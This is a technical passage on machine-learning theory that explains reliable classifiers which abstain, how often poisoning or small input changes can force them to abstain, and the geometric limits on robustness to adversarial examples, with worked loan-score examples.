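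The star number s can be infinite even for a simple class. For intervals on a line, each rule gives label 1 to inputs between two endpoints and 0 to the rest. A tiny interval can pick out any single point, so s is infinite. If every interval must be at least 0.1 wide and inputs lie between 0 and 1, Hanneke and Yang's bounds put s between 20 and 22. Ordinary learning depends instead on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every combination of labels. This is only 2 for intervals, so an ordinary learner needs few examples.

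The star number describes the worst case, whereas the disagreement coefficient, θ, describes one true rule, h*, and one distribution. For each q, it uses all the rules in H that differ from h* on at most a share q of natural inputs. The share of inputs on which at least two of these rules disagree is divided by q. The disagreement coefficient is the largest such ratio over all q above some small cutoff, or 1 if no ratio exceeds 1.

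For thresholds on evenly spread inputs, a rule that differs from h* on at most a share q of inputs has a cutoff within q of h*'s cutoff, on either side. The region where such rules can disagree with h* covers a share 2q, so θ = 2. Ordinary learning theory guarantees that, given enough examples, every rule in the version space differs from h* on at most a small share q of inputs, so the clean abstention rate is at most θ × q. When θ is large, rules that are each nearly right make their few mistakes in many different places, and the predictor has to abstain in all of those places.

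When the rules are intervals and the inputs are evenly spread, how often a reliable predictor abstains depends greatly on the true rule. If the true interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7, θ is 4, and a reliable predictor trained on 199 examples abstains on about 2% of inputs. If the true interval is a single point, all the training labels are almost certainly 0. Any new input could then be the point labelled 1, so the predictor abstains on every new input, however many examples it has.

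According to Hanneke and Yang, the largest value of θ, over all distributions and true rules, is exactly the star number. They studied these quantities in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which labels to request. One classic algorithm requests labels only for inputs whose labels it can't deduce from the ones it already has, and a reliable predictor would abstain on exactly those inputs.

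### Classes that defeat reliable learning

Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, proved that reliable and useful learning is impossible for some very simple classes. One consists of rules that approve a form if certain boxes are all ticked, and the number of examples needed to learn it grows faster than any polynomial in the number of boxes. For example, if a form has 20 boxes and approval requires all 20, every form with exactly 10 ticks is refused. But for each of these forms, the class also contains a rule that requires just those 10 boxes, which would approve that form and refuse every other form with 10 ticks. There are 184,756 forms with 10 ticks, and the predictor has to abstain on each one until it appears in the training data.

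Rectangles are worse, because Kivinen proved that no finite number of examples is enough to learn them reliably and usefully. Suppose the correct label is 1 inside some rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides and 0 outside it. Half of the inputs are the point (0, 0), with label 1, and the other half are spread along the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with label 0. For any new point on the line, the rectangle with opposite corners at (0, 0) and the new point contains no other point of the line, so it fits all the training data and gives the new point label 1. The predictor therefore has to abstain on the whole line except the training points, and its clean abstention rate stays at 50% however many examples it trains on.

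El-Yaniv and Wiener found a similar failure for linear classifiers. They placed the inputs on two arcs in the plane that bulge towards each other, with label 1 on one arc and 0 on the other. For any new point on an arc, some straight line separates the training points on that arc from both the new point and the other arc. The predictor therefore abstains on every new input, although an ordinary learner could separate the two arcs with a line.

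This distribution was constructed as a bad case. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that the clean abstention rate for linear classifiers goes to zero as m grows if the inputs come from a mixture of finitely many bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters. But their bound contains a factor of log m, raised to a power that grows with the square of the number of coordinates. For an image with 3,000 coordinates, the bound guarantees nothing at any realistic number of examples.

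*Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) describes reliable learners that can make more informative queries than asking for an input's label. They can learn some classes that would require an infeasible or infinite number of examples to learn from labels alone.

### Why changing the input cannot cause an error

The proof that the predictor never errs does not depend on where x came from. It holds for a typical applicant's score, a score that an attacker chose after studying the training data and the code, and an input that would never occur naturally. Balcan and colleagues likewise observe that if an answer is guaranteed to be correct, it is still correct when an attacker has altered the input at test time.

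In the loan example, an attacker can move an applicant from 0.52 to 0.50, where the predictor abstains. The attacker can also move an applicant from 0.49 to 0.51, where the predictor approves, and approval is the correct label for 0.51 under the true cutoff. But whenever the predictor gives a label for a score, it matches the true rule's label for that score.

The bounds on abstention offer no such protection, because they assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. An attacker who chooses the input can look for one in the disagreement region, where the predictor abstains.

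The guarantee against errors requires three premises: the true rule belongs to H, the training labels are correct, and the same rule determines the correct labels at test time. It holds however strong or well informed the attacker is. It also holds however large r is, as long as "correct" means the true label of the altered input.

### If some training labels are wrong

Wrong labels can break the simple version-space predictor. If one past applicant who scored 0.8 was wrongly recorded as refused, no threshold fits the data and the version space is empty. It is worse if the wrong labels happen to fit some other threshold, because the predictor then gives wrong answers without warning. Rivest and Sloan noted in 1988 that their procedure could be changed to tolerate a little malicious noise, though with a somewhat weaker guarantee.

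*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives the predictor a corruption budget, the largest share of the training examples that an attacker may have replaced. The predictor keeps every rule whose error rate on the training data is within the budget, not just those that fit perfectly, and answers only if all the rules it keeps agree. The true rule can err only on examples that the attacker corrupted, so it is among the rules kept, and a unanimous answer matches it and is therefore correct. The guarantee also holds if the attacker both poisons the training data within the budget and alters the test input.

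A larger budget makes the predictor abstain more often. If up to 5 of the 199 loan examples may be corrupt, the predictor has to keep every threshold that makes at most 5 errors, even if all the examples are clean. It then abstains on scores between the sixth applicant below the true cutoff and the sixth above, which is on average about 6% of the score range instead of 1%.

An attacker who actually corrupts the data, and chooses which five examples to corrupt, can force an abstention on any one score out to about the eleventh applicant on either side of the true cutoff, or about 11% of the range. If ten applicants lie between the cutoff and that score, relabelling five of them leaves a wrong threshold just beyond the score with only five errors, which is within the budget.

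Balcan, Blum and colleagues proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds on where a predictor can guarantee that its answer is correct, so a better method could gain little. Earlier defences against poisoning guaranteed only that the answer would not change. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a related problem in which an attacker inserts inputs into the stream from which the predictor keeps learning.

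### If the true rule is not in the class

This is the most serious objection for photographs, because nobody can write down a class of rules and show that it contains the one people use to recognise horses.

Suppose the bank also refuses everybody who scores between 0.80 and 0.81, where it once found a batch of forged applications. No threshold rule does this. With 199 training examples, there is about a 13% chance that none falls in this band. The version space then looks normal, and the predictor approves everyone in the band. Without an attacker, it errs on 1% of applicants. An attacker with r = 0.02 can move anyone who scores between 0.78 and 0.83 into the band, so errors under the true label loss rise to 5%. In the other 87% of cases, at least one example contradicts every threshold that fits the rest. The version space is then empty, which at least shows that the premise is false.

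The agnostic version of the predictor doesn't assume that any rule in H is perfect. It keeps the rules whose training error is close to the lowest in H, and it answers where they all agree. El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, showed that under a condition on the noise, it can match the performance of the best rule in H on the inputs it answers. They used the disagreement coefficient to bound how often it abstains. Finding the lowest training error is computationally hard for many classes, so this method is difficult to run exactly.

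The agnostic guarantee is much weaker under attack. The best threshold and the other good thresholds all approve the forged applications, so the predictor still answers wrongly in the band. Balcan, Blum and colleagues state that an attacker can make their agnostic learner err only on inputs where every low-error rule in the class also errs.

How reassuring this is depends on how often good rules share their mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues found that one adversarial example often fools several networks, so shared mistakes do happen. But a mistake shared by a few networks is weak evidence that every low-error rule in the class makes it. If H contains every function that a large network can compute, it probably contains a low-error rule that classifies the altered image correctly. The predictor would then abstain, but it might also abstain on almost every other image.

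### If the class can fit anything

Suppose the bank's analysts learn that forged batches exist and enlarge H to allow a threshold plus one refused band of any width. The true rule is now in H, and the first premise is more plausible. But if no training example has revealed a band, any score that isn't in the training data could be inside a very narrow one, so the predictor abstains on all such scores and is useless.

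*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2025) addresses this by ranking the rules from simple to complex. The predictor finds the simplest rule that fits the training data and gives that rule's label y for the input. It also reports c_low, the complexity of that rule, and c_high, the complexity of the simplest rule that fits the training data but gives the input a different label.

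If the true rule's complexity is below c_high, then y is correct. If y were wrong, the true rule would be a fitting rule that gives a different label, so its complexity would be at least c_high. If c_high is no larger than c_low, the data and the ranking don't favour either label, and the predictor abstains. To allow for poisoning, the predictor can count as fitting any rule that makes at most a stated number of errors on the training data.

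One measure of complexity for rules on a line is the number of times the label switches. In the loan data, a plain threshold switches once. The predictor then treats three kinds of new score as follows:

| New score | c_low | c_high | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, between the highest refusal and the lowest approval | 1 | 1 | abstain |
| 0.80, with approved applicants on both sides | 1 | 3 | approve, if the true rule switches at most twice |
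| Above the highest training score | 1 | 2 | approve, if the true rule switches only once |

A user who thinks a refused band is possible shouldn't rely on the answer at 0.80, because a rule with such a band switches three times.

Blum and Saless proved that, for a given limit on complexity, no predictor of this kind can guarantee answers on more inputs than theirs does. But the user has to supply the limit and cannot confirm it from the training data. I don't consider this a flaw, since every reliable predictor needs some assumption about the true rule, and here the user can at least see how much each answer depends on that assumption.

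The predictor also still has to compute c_high, which in general means solving a new fitting problem for every input, although Blum and Saless found much faster methods for some special cases.

They also consider measures that depend on the input, such as 1 divided by the input's distance from a rule's decision boundary. A user of this measure assumes that the true boundary doesn't pass close to the input. Under attack, that assumption has to hold for the altered input, which can be up to r closer to the boundary than the natural input.

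### If the rule is different at test time

If the bank raises its cutoff from 0.5 to 0.55, the old predictor still approves everyone who scores between 0.504 and 0.55. These approvals are now wrong, even without an attack. No learner can detect such a change from the old data alone, so the bank has to collect new labels.

A change in the applicants is less harmful. If a recession lowers most people's scores but the cutoff stays the same, every answer is still correct, and only the abstention rate changes. Balcan and colleagues extend the disagreement coefficient to bound how often a predictor trained on one distribution abstains on another.

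An attack can also change an input so that the rule no longer gives the correct answer, as when somebody erases a tumour from a scan. The stability loss then applies, and an answer can be wrong even if the input is in the agreement region. Balcan and colleagues proved that the best reliable predictor for this loss answers on an input z only if every input that the attacker could have changed into z is in the agreement region and has the same label as z.

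For the loan predictor with r = 0.02, this widens the abstention range by 0.02 on each side, from 0.497–0.504 to 0.477–0.524, and raises the clean abstention rate from 0.7% to 4.7%. Under the incentive-aware loss, only applicants who deserve refusal alter their scores, so no applicant who deserves approval has a lowered score. The predictor can therefore safely refuse everyone up to 0.497 and abstain only between 0.497 and 0.524, which covers 2.7% of applicants.

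## How often a small change can force abstention

The version-space predictor abstains exactly on the disagreement region, so an attacker who wants an abstention only has to move the input into that region. If D is the disagreement region, then

forced abstention rate = Pr[ there is a z in D with d(x, z) ≤ r ].

This is the probability that a natural input lies within r of D. No other reliable predictor can answer anywhere in D, so none can have a lower forced rate.

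### Why more data helps so little

In the loan example, the predictor trained on 199 applicants abstains between 0.497 and 0.504. An attacker with r = 0.02 can therefore force an abstention on anyone who scores between 0.477 and 0.524. The clean rate is 0.7% and the forced rate is 4.7%. Averaged over training sets, the forced rate is about

2/(m + 1) + 2r,

which is 5% for m = 199. It falls to 4.1% with 1,999 examples and to 4.01% with 19,999, but never below 2r, or 4%.

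Narrowing the gap does not stop the attacker, who needs only one score inside it. An attacker who doesn't know where the gap is can find it by repeatedly submitting the midpoint between the highest score known to be refused and the lowest score known to be approved. For a gap 0.007 wide, this takes at most eight tries.

The forced rate would drop to zero if the gap closed, which can happen if scores come in whole thousandths. Once the training data include an applicant refused at 0.499 and one approved at 0.500, all the remaining thresholds agree on every possible score. With 10,000 examples, the chance that at least one of these scores is missing is about 1 in 10,000. Digital images also have finitely many possible values, but far too many for a training set to determine every label this way.

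The term 2r comes from the even spread of scores. Suppose the same predictor is later used on applicants whose scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. The share of applicants near the cutoff is now five times as large, so the clean rate is 3.5% and the forced rate is 23.5%.

The forced rate also grows with the number of boundaries. Suppose the true rule switches between refusal and approval at ten well-separated cutoffs, and the learner knows there are at most ten. If 1,999 examples reveal all ten switches, the predictor abstains in ten gaps with an average length of about 0.001, so its clean rate is about 1%. An attacker with r = 0.02 adds another 4% at each cutoff, which brings the forced rate to about 41%.

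### When there is a gap between the classes

Real classes may be further apart than this. Suppose half of the applicants score between 0 and 0.4 and half between 0.6 and 1, with scores evenly spread within each range. The true cutoff is 0.5, the learner has 200 examples, and the attacker has r = 0.05. The figures below come from a direct calculation for this example, not a published result.

The highest refused training score is typically about 0.396 and the lowest approved one about 0.604. Every threshold between them fits the data, so the plain version-space predictor abstains on that range. Only about 1% of natural applicants score there, so the clean abstention rate is low. But the attacker can push any applicant who scores between 0.346 and 0.4, or between 0.6 and 0.654, into the range. Those two intervals contain 13.5% of applicants, which is the forced abstention rate.

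The problem comes from thresholds such as 0.397, which fit the training data but lie very close to it. A second learner assumes that the true cutoff is at least 0.1 away from every natural score. It can then discard all thresholds within 0.1 of a training example, which typically leaves only those between 0.496 and 0.504. The attacker can raise a refused applicant's score to at most 0.45 and lower an approved applicant's score to no less than 0.55. Neither score reaches the range where the second predictor abstains, so its forced abstention rate is zero.

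The attack on the second predictor works only if the training data contain no score between 0.35 and 0.40, or none between 0.60 and 0.65. The chance of that is about 1 in 200,000. But an attacker with a larger radius can reach the remaining gap. At r = 0.12, the second predictor has a forced rate of about 6%, compared with 31% for the plain predictor.

The second learner uses a complexity limit of the kind Blum and Saless propose. One measure they consider is 1 divided by the margin, the distance from a rule's boundary to the nearest data point, so a margin of at least 0.1 means a complexity of at most 10. One version of their measure also counts the test input as a data point, but a learner using it would discard the correct rule if an attacker had moved an applicant from 0.40 to 0.45.

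Ordinary data cannot show whether the assumption about the margin is true. Suppose the true cutoff is 0.41. Nobody naturally scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so the training labels don't change and the second predictor still makes no errors on unaltered applicants. But an attacker can now raise any score of 0.36 or more to one that deserves approval, and the predictor refuses it. Under the true label loss, it errs on 5% of applicants, and the plain predictor would have abstained on nearly all of them. Under the stability loss, these refusals would be correct, because the applicants deserved refusal before the attack.

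### The reliability radius

The two loan predictors either answer or abstain. Balcan and colleagues' predictor returns a label and a number ρ, the reliability radius, which is how strong an attack the answer can withstand.

- If ρ is positive, the answer has zero loss as long as the attacker moved the input by less than ρ.
- If ρ is 0, the answer is the true label of the input as received, with no promise about attacks.
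- If ρ is −1, the predictor abstains.

The learner doesn't need to know the attacker's strength in advance. A bank that expects changes of up to 0.02 can use only the answers with a radius above 0.02 and send the other applications to a human.

The radius depends on the loss. Under the true label and constrained adversary losses, it is infinite throughout the agreement region, because a correct answer for the altered input stays correct however far the attacker moved it. Under the stability loss, the answer must also be right for any input the attacker might have started from. In the original loan example, the radius for approving an application with a score of 0.60 is its distance from the disagreement region, 0.096. At 0.52 the radius is only 0.016, which is too small for the bank because the applicant may have started at 0.50, where the right label is unknown. Under the incentive-aware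 loss, approvals have the same radius as under the stability loss, but refusals have an infinite radius because nobody who deserves approval would lower their own score.

For a required radius r₂, the robustly-reliable region is the set of inputs on which the predictor returns ρ ≥ r₂. Balcan and colleagues determined the largest such region for each of the four losses, and showed that a version-space predictor achieves it:

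| Loss | Largest robustly-reliable region, for r₂ > 0 |
|---|---|
| Constrained adversary, true label | the agreement region |
| Stability | inputs whose whole surroundings, out to r₂, lie in the agreement region and have one label |
| Incentive-aware | the stability region for label 1, and the agreement region for label 0 |

The proof for the stability loss covers each way an input z could fail the condition. Suppose some x within r₂ of z lies in the disagreement region. The attacker may have started from x, and two rules that fit all the training data give x different labels, so any answer at z would be wrong under at least one of them. Now suppose x is in the agreement region but has a different label from z. The attacker may have started from x or may have left z alone, and no single answer is right for both. In either case, the predictor cannot guarantee a radius of r₂.

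This second situation can't arise from small continuous changes to a loan score, because there is always a range of disagreement between the refusals and the approvals. It can arise if the attacker can make the score jump. Suppose an applicant at 0.45 can buy a certificate that adds exactly 0.1 to the score. The applicant then moves to 0.55 without passing through the abstention range. Under the stability loss, the predictor has to abstain at 0.55, because this applicant now has the same score as one who reached 0.55 honestly. Balcan and colleagues extended their result to arbitrary sets of allowed changes, so it covers attacks like this one.

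### From the region to the rate

We can learn little about an attack from the share of natural inputs in the robustly-reliable region, because altered inputs may lie where natural inputs almost never occur.

Balcan and colleagues therefore also define a safely-reliable region, which consists of natural inputs. An input x belongs to it if, after any change of size up to r₁, the predictor still returns a radius of at least r₂. (For the constrained adversary and incentive-aware losses, only the changes that those attackers would make count.) If the predictor abstains whenever its radius is below r₂, then

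forced abstention rate = 1 − Pr[ x is in the safely-reliable region ].

The radius r₁ is how far the attacker moves the input, and r₂ is how strong an attack the user wants the answer to withstand. Under the true label loss, r₂ makes no difference, and r₁ is the same as r. Under the stability loss, the two radii add, because the predictor needs a distance of r₂ between the altered input and the disagreement region, and the attacker can move the input r₁ closer to that region before the predictor sees it. In the problems below, a natural input is therefore safe if it is more than r₁ + r₂ from the disagreement region.

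For the original loan predictor, with both radii equal to 0.02, the rates are:

| Loss | Abstains between | Clean rate | Attack works between | Forced rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 0.497 and 0.504 | 0.7% | 0.477 and 0.524 | 4.7% |
| Stability | 0.477 and 0.524 | 4.7% | 0.457 and 0.544 | 8.7% |
| Incentive-aware | 0.497 and 0.524 | 2.7% | 0.477 and 0.524 | 4.7% |

The constrained adversary loss gives the same rates as the true label loss. An attacker who isn't allowed to change the true label can still move an applicant from 0.48 to 0.499, which is inside the abstention range but below the true cutoff.

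The stability row shows how often insisting on the original label forces abstention. Even if the attacker is weaker than expected, with r₁ = 0.01, the rate falls only to 6.7%.

### Linear separators in many dimensions

The same pattern holds for some problems with many coordinates. Balcan and colleagues proved a bound for linear separators whose boundary passes through the origin. Each separator has a weight vector w of length 1 and labels x by the sign of w·x, where w·x is the sum of each coordinate of x times its weight. Since w has length 1, the absolute value of w·x is the distance from x to the boundary.

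The inputs must come from an isotropic log-concave distribution. Isotropic means that the average input is zero, the coordinates are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. Log-concave means that the logarithm of the density is concave, which gives the distribution a single peak without holes or heavy tails. Examples are the Gaussian distribution and, after rescaling, the uniform distribution over any convex shape.

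Let d, without brackets, be the number of coordinates. Given a number of examples proportional to (d + ln(1/p))/ε², and L2 changes, the following holds with probability at least 1 − p:

- Under the true label loss, the safely-reliable region has probability at least 1 − 2r − Õ(√d · ε).
- Under the stability loss, it has probability at least 1 − 2(r₁ + r₂) − Õ(√d · ε).
- Under the incentive-aware loss, it has probability at least 1 − (r₁ + r₂) − Õ(√d · ε).

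The symbol Õ hides constant and logarithmic factors. So under the true label loss, the forced abstention rate is at most 2r plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows, as with loan thresholds.

The proof has five steps:

1. With this many examples, every separator that fits the training data differs from the true one on at most a share ε of natural inputs.
2. Under these distributions, two separators at an angle θ to each other disagree on at least a constant times θ of the inputs. Every separator in the version space is therefore within an angle of order ε of the true one.
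3. Tilting w by a small angle changes w·x by at most that angle times the length of x. Nearly all inputs have a length of at most √d times a logarithmic factor, so w·x changes by at most about √d · ε. If a typical input is further than this from the true boundary, all the surviving separators agree on it.
4. A change of size r brings an input closer to the true boundary by at most r. An input of typical length is therefore safe if it starts further than r + Õ(√d · ε) from the boundary.
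5. The signed distance to the true boundary has a density of at most 1. A slab that extends a distance s on each side of the boundary therefore contains at most a share 2s of inputs. Putting in the distance from step 4 gives the bound, and the few unusually long inputs add only another term of order √d · ε.

For the stability loss, the safe distance grows to r₁ + r₂ plus the learning term, which gives the second bound.

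Steps 2 and 5 use facts from *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (Balcan and Long, 2012), which also shows that the disagreement coefficient for this problem is O(√d · log(1/ε)). Multiplying this coefficient by ε gives the usual bound on the clean abstention rate, which is the Õ(√d · ε) term.

### How large the two terms are

With 3,000 coordinates, the theorem's rate requires about 90 billion examples to bring √d · ε down to 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. But Balcan and Long proved that a number of examples proportional to d/ε, rather than d/ε², is enough for every separator that fits the data to have an error of at most ε. Using their result in step 1 reduces the number to about 16 million and leaves the rest of the proof unchanged.

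The term 2r does not shrink with more training data. It is somewhat pessimistic, because it assumes the highest possible density at the boundary. For Gaussian inputs, the share within r of the boundary is about 0.8r when r is small. The attacker can force abstention on practically all of these, because any finite training set leaves some room to tilt the separator. Balcan and colleagues proved that if no training example lies exactly on the true boundary, inputs close enough to the boundary are in the disagreement region, excluding inputs very near the origin or very far from it. Such inputs exist on both sides of the boundary, so the bound for the true label loss also applies to the constrained adversary loss.

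The bound is useful only when r is small compared with the inputs. At r = 0.05 it allows a forced rate of 10% plus the learning term. But with 3,000 coordinates, a typical input has a length of about √3,000, or 55, so a change of 0.05 is less than a thousandth of that length. If the attacker may instead change every coordinate by 0.01, a hundredth of its standard deviation, the total L2 change is 0.55. Then 2r is greater than 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing. If the inputs are Gaussian and the weights are all equal in size, this attacker can reach the boundary from about 42% of inputs.

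The assumption of log-concave inputs also rules out the most favourable case, in which an empty space separates the two classes. Under this assumption, the density of the distance to the boundary is at least 1/8 at zero, so inputs can fall arbitrarily close to the boundary. If there were an empty space and the learner knew about it, the learner might not be forced to abstain at all.

Another restriction is that the boundary must pass through the origin. According to *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, if inputs with d coordinates are spread evenly over a ball and the boundary may be anywhere, a clean abstention rate of ε can require about (1/ε)^((d+1)/2) examples. For 10 coordinates and a rate of 1%, that is about 100 billion examples, ignoring factors that depend on d.

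The hard case is when the true boundary misses the ball, so all the training labels are the same. A flat boundary could still cut off any input outside the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex shape containing them all, so the predictor has to abstain on every such input. In many dimensions, the hull of even a large sample leaves out most of the ball. A boundary through the centre can't cut off a small piece because it always cuts the ball in half.

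### Curved boundaries

Balcan and colleagues have a similar result for curved boundaries. Inputs now have d + 1 coordinates between 0 and 1, and the boundary is a surface whose height, the last coordinate, is a smooth function f of the other d. Inputs above the surface get label 1 and inputs below it get label 0. A constant C limits the slope of f and its higher derivatives up to an order set by a number α, which must exceed d. The density of inputs lies everywhere between two positive numbers, a and b. Then, for L2 changes under the true label loss,

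forced abstention rate ≤ 2b(C + 1)r + O( b · (ε/a)^(α/(d+α)) ).

The first term accounts for the attacker moving the input up or down by r and sideways by r, to where the surface may be up to Cr higher or lower. The attacker can therefore reach a steeper boundary from farther above or below. For the stability loss, r₁ + r₂ replaces r.

The second term comes from the learner's uncertainty about the surface. Smoothness limits how narrow a spike can be, so two smooth surfaces with only a small volume between them must be close everywhere. Without smoothness, they could still be far apart at a narrow spike. For a curve in the plane with α = 2, the term is of order ε^(2/3), which is 0.01 when ε is 0.001. As α grows, the exponent approaches 1.

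The condition α > d is mild for a curve in the plane but extreme for an image, where it would mean limits on thousands of successive derivatives. The theorem also gives the number of examples in terms of the VC dimension, which is infinite for this class, so the stated number is infinite too. The VC dimension is infinite because nearly flat surfaces with tiny bumps and dips can give any number of inputs at the same height every combination of labels. A different argument can show that a finite training set suffices, although the formula for its size changes. Finitely many surfaces are enough to approximate all the others closely, and the density limit b ensures that close surfaces disagree on few inputs.

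### Computing the radius

Under the true label loss, the predictor only has to determine whether the input is in the agreement region, which takes two checks of whether a rule fits. Under the stability loss, it needs the distance from the input to the disagreement region. Engineers also need that distance for natural inputs to measure the forced abstention rate.

For linear separators and L2 changes, Balcan and colleagues write the calculation as an optimization problem. Given an input z, find two weight vectors w and w′ and a point z′ that make

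‖z − z′‖²

as small as possible, subject to three conditions:

- w and w′ both label every training example correctly.
- (w·z′)(w′·z′) ≤ 0, so the two separators disagree on z′ or at least one has z′ on its boundary.
- w and w′ both have length 1.

The square root of the minimum is the reliability radius. If z is in the agreement region, the radius is also the shortest distance from z to the boundary of any separator that fits the data.

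In the version published at NeurIPS 2023, Balcan and colleagues leave out the last condition, on length, and describe the problem as a linearly constrained quadratic program that a computer can solve efficiently. Without that condition, w and w′ can both be zero, so z′ = z satisfies the remaining conditions and the radius is zero for every input. The second condition also isn't linear, because it multiplies unknowns together. In a revised version, Balcan and colleagues add the condition on length, describe the problem as a non-linear constrained optimization, and suggest using general-purpose solvers.

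Such solvers can stop at a solution that is not the best one, and the distance they return is then too long. If a predictor relies on that distance, its guarantee may be too strong, and an attacker may be able to cause an error. An engineer who uses the distance to measure the forced abstention rate will get a rate that is too low, just as a weak attack makes a network's robust accuracy look too high.

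Balcan and colleagues extend the method to other classes in which any straight line between two inputs with different true labels passes through the disagreement region. Linear separators and the smooth boundaries above both have this property. They also give a relaxed version that doesn't require the two rules to fit the data perfectly. It looks for rules h and h′ and a point z′ that minimise

‖z − z′‖² + λ · [ error of h on the training data plus z′ labelled 0 + error of h′ on the training data plus z′ labelled 1 ].

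The number λ sets the penalty for mistakes in the relaxed problem. The solution of the exact problem makes no mistakes, so its objective value in the relaxed problem is the square of the true radius. The best relaxed solution has an objective value no larger than that, and its penalty can't be negative, so its distance is at most the true radius. Underestimating the radius can cause needless abstentions but not errors.

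The radius that the method returns depends heavily on λ. For a score of 0.60 in the loan predictor, the true radius is 0.096, and adding z′ to the 199 training examples makes 200. If λ is below 200 × 0.096², or about 1.84, the optimal solution leaves z′ at 0.60 and makes one mistake, so the method returns a radius of zero. Above that value, it returns exactly 0.096. A λ that is too small therefore makes the predictor most cautious about the inputs furthest from the cutoff, which are the safest.

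The relaxed method still needs the best solution, not just a good one. Its proof also assumes that a rule with no mistakes has a penalty of exactly zero. The smooth losses usually used to train neural networks stay slightly above zero even when every label is right, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to them.

A method for linear separators that takes less computation trains only one separator and checks how far the input is from its boundary. The predictor answers if this distance exceeds r by a safety margin of order √d · ε, up to a logarithmic factor, and the input's norm is not unusually large. But this test is reliable only with high probability and only for log-concave inputs, and the margin contains an unspecified constant.

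Balcan and colleagues leave open how to implement their predictor efficiently for neural networks. The predictor would have to search among all networks that fit the training data for one whose answer changes close to z. Finding such a network justifies abstaining, but failing to find one does little to show that none exists, because training explores only a tiny part of the possible weights.

They also leave open how to learn reliably under more general losses. For example, a bank might accept either the old label or the new one when an applicant moves from 0.49 to 0.51. The predictor could then safely answer on some inputs where the stability loss requires it to abstain, but the four results above do not describe the largest region where it could safely answer.

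## Limits set by high-dimensional geometry

The forced abstention rates calculated so far depend on the class of rules and on where its disagreement region lies. A more general argument uses only the distribution of inputs and the clean abstention rate. It shows that for some high-dimensional distributions, the forced rate is high whatever the shape of the region where the predictor abstains.

### Concentration of measure

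In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads exceeds 5,116 only about 1% of the time, but almost every sequence is close to one of these rare sequences. A sequence with 5,000 heads needs only 117 tails changed to heads. For 95% of all sequences, changing at most 199 tosses, or 2%, is enough. With only 100 tosses, the corresponding figure is about 20%.

Concentration of measure means that slightly enlarging any set of non-negligible probability always produces a set of large probability (*Large Deviations Principle for Isoperimetry and Its Equivalence to Nonlinear Log-Sobolev Inequalities*, 2025). This applies to every set with a probability of 1%, even one chosen to be as far as possible from everything else.

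Let p be the probability that a predictor fails on a natural input, either by erring or by abstaining. If the inputs are concentrated, nearly all of them lie close to an input on which the predictor fails. For a classifier that always answers, these failures are errors. A reliable predictor makes no errors, so p is its clean abstention rate, and the limit applies entirely to how often an adversary can force it to abstain.

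### The Gaussian case

The exact limit is known for the standard Gaussian distribution, in which the coordinates are independent and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Φ(t) be the probability that one such coordinate is at most t, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that if a set has probability p, the inputs within L2 distance r of it have probability at least

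Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r).

If p is a reliable predictor's clean abstention rate, this is the lowest forced rate it could have:

| r | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 37% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 75% | 46% | 4% |
| 4 | 95% | 82% | 23% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 97% | 60% |

The number of coordinates does not appear in the formula, but it determines how small these changes are relative to a typical input. With 3,072 coordinates, as in a CIFAR-10 picture, a typical Gaussian input has a length of about 55, so a change of length 4 is about 7% of that.

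Half-spaces attain the bound. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For example, the inputs whose first coordinate is above 2.33 form a half-space with a probability of 1%. The inputs within a distance of 2 of this set are those whose first coordinate is above 0.33, and they have a probability of 37%. For any other set with a probability of 1%, the inputs within the same distance have a probability of at least 37%.

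A predictor that abstains only in a half-space far from the center of the distribution would therefore be the least vulnerable to forced abstention. But a reliable predictor has to abstain near the boundary between the labels, which may run through the middle of the distribution. If it abstains on a thin slab there that contains 1% of inputs, an attacker with r = 1 can force abstention on 69% of inputs, compared with 9% for the half-space.

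The same inequality also gives a limit that does not depend on p. Suppose the two labels are equally common. Since Φ⁻¹(1/2) = 0, at least Φ(r) of all inputs are within r of an input labelled 0. Only half of all inputs are labelled 0 themselves, so at least Φ(r) − 1/2 are labelled 1 and within r of the other label. The same is true with the labels swapped. The attacker can therefore change the true label of at least

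2Φ(r) − 1

of all inputs, which is 68% at r = 1 and 95% at r = 2. For linear separators and the smooth surfaces considered earlier, a straight line between two inputs with different labels passes through the disagreement region, so the attacker can stop there and force an abstention. The forced rate is then at least 2Φ(r) − 1, however much training data the learner has.

This also makes the table less alarming for photographs. Under these assumptions, an attacker who can force abstention on most inputs can also change the true class of most inputs. If people still recognise nearly every photograph after a change of a certain size, then photographs do not follow the assumed distribution at that scale.

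### From spheres to general distributions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied the argument to errors only. Their classifier had to tell which of two spheres an input was on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million inputs and found no errors in 20 million test inputs. But an attack that kept each input on its own sphere found a nearest error that was on average only 0.18 away. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random inputs on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

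They proved that if a classifier errs on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

−Φ⁻¹(p) / √d,

where d is the number of coordinates. The best arrangement of the errors is a cap, the part of the sphere cut off by a flat boundary. At an error rate of 1%, the distance is about 0.10. Doubling it requires an error rate of about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three different designs, and all came close to this limit whenever their error rates were high enough to measure.

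Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, considered changed predictions, whether or not they are errors. They assumed that a smooth function, the generator, turns Gaussian vectors into images. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, and the classifier gives no label to more than half of the images, then

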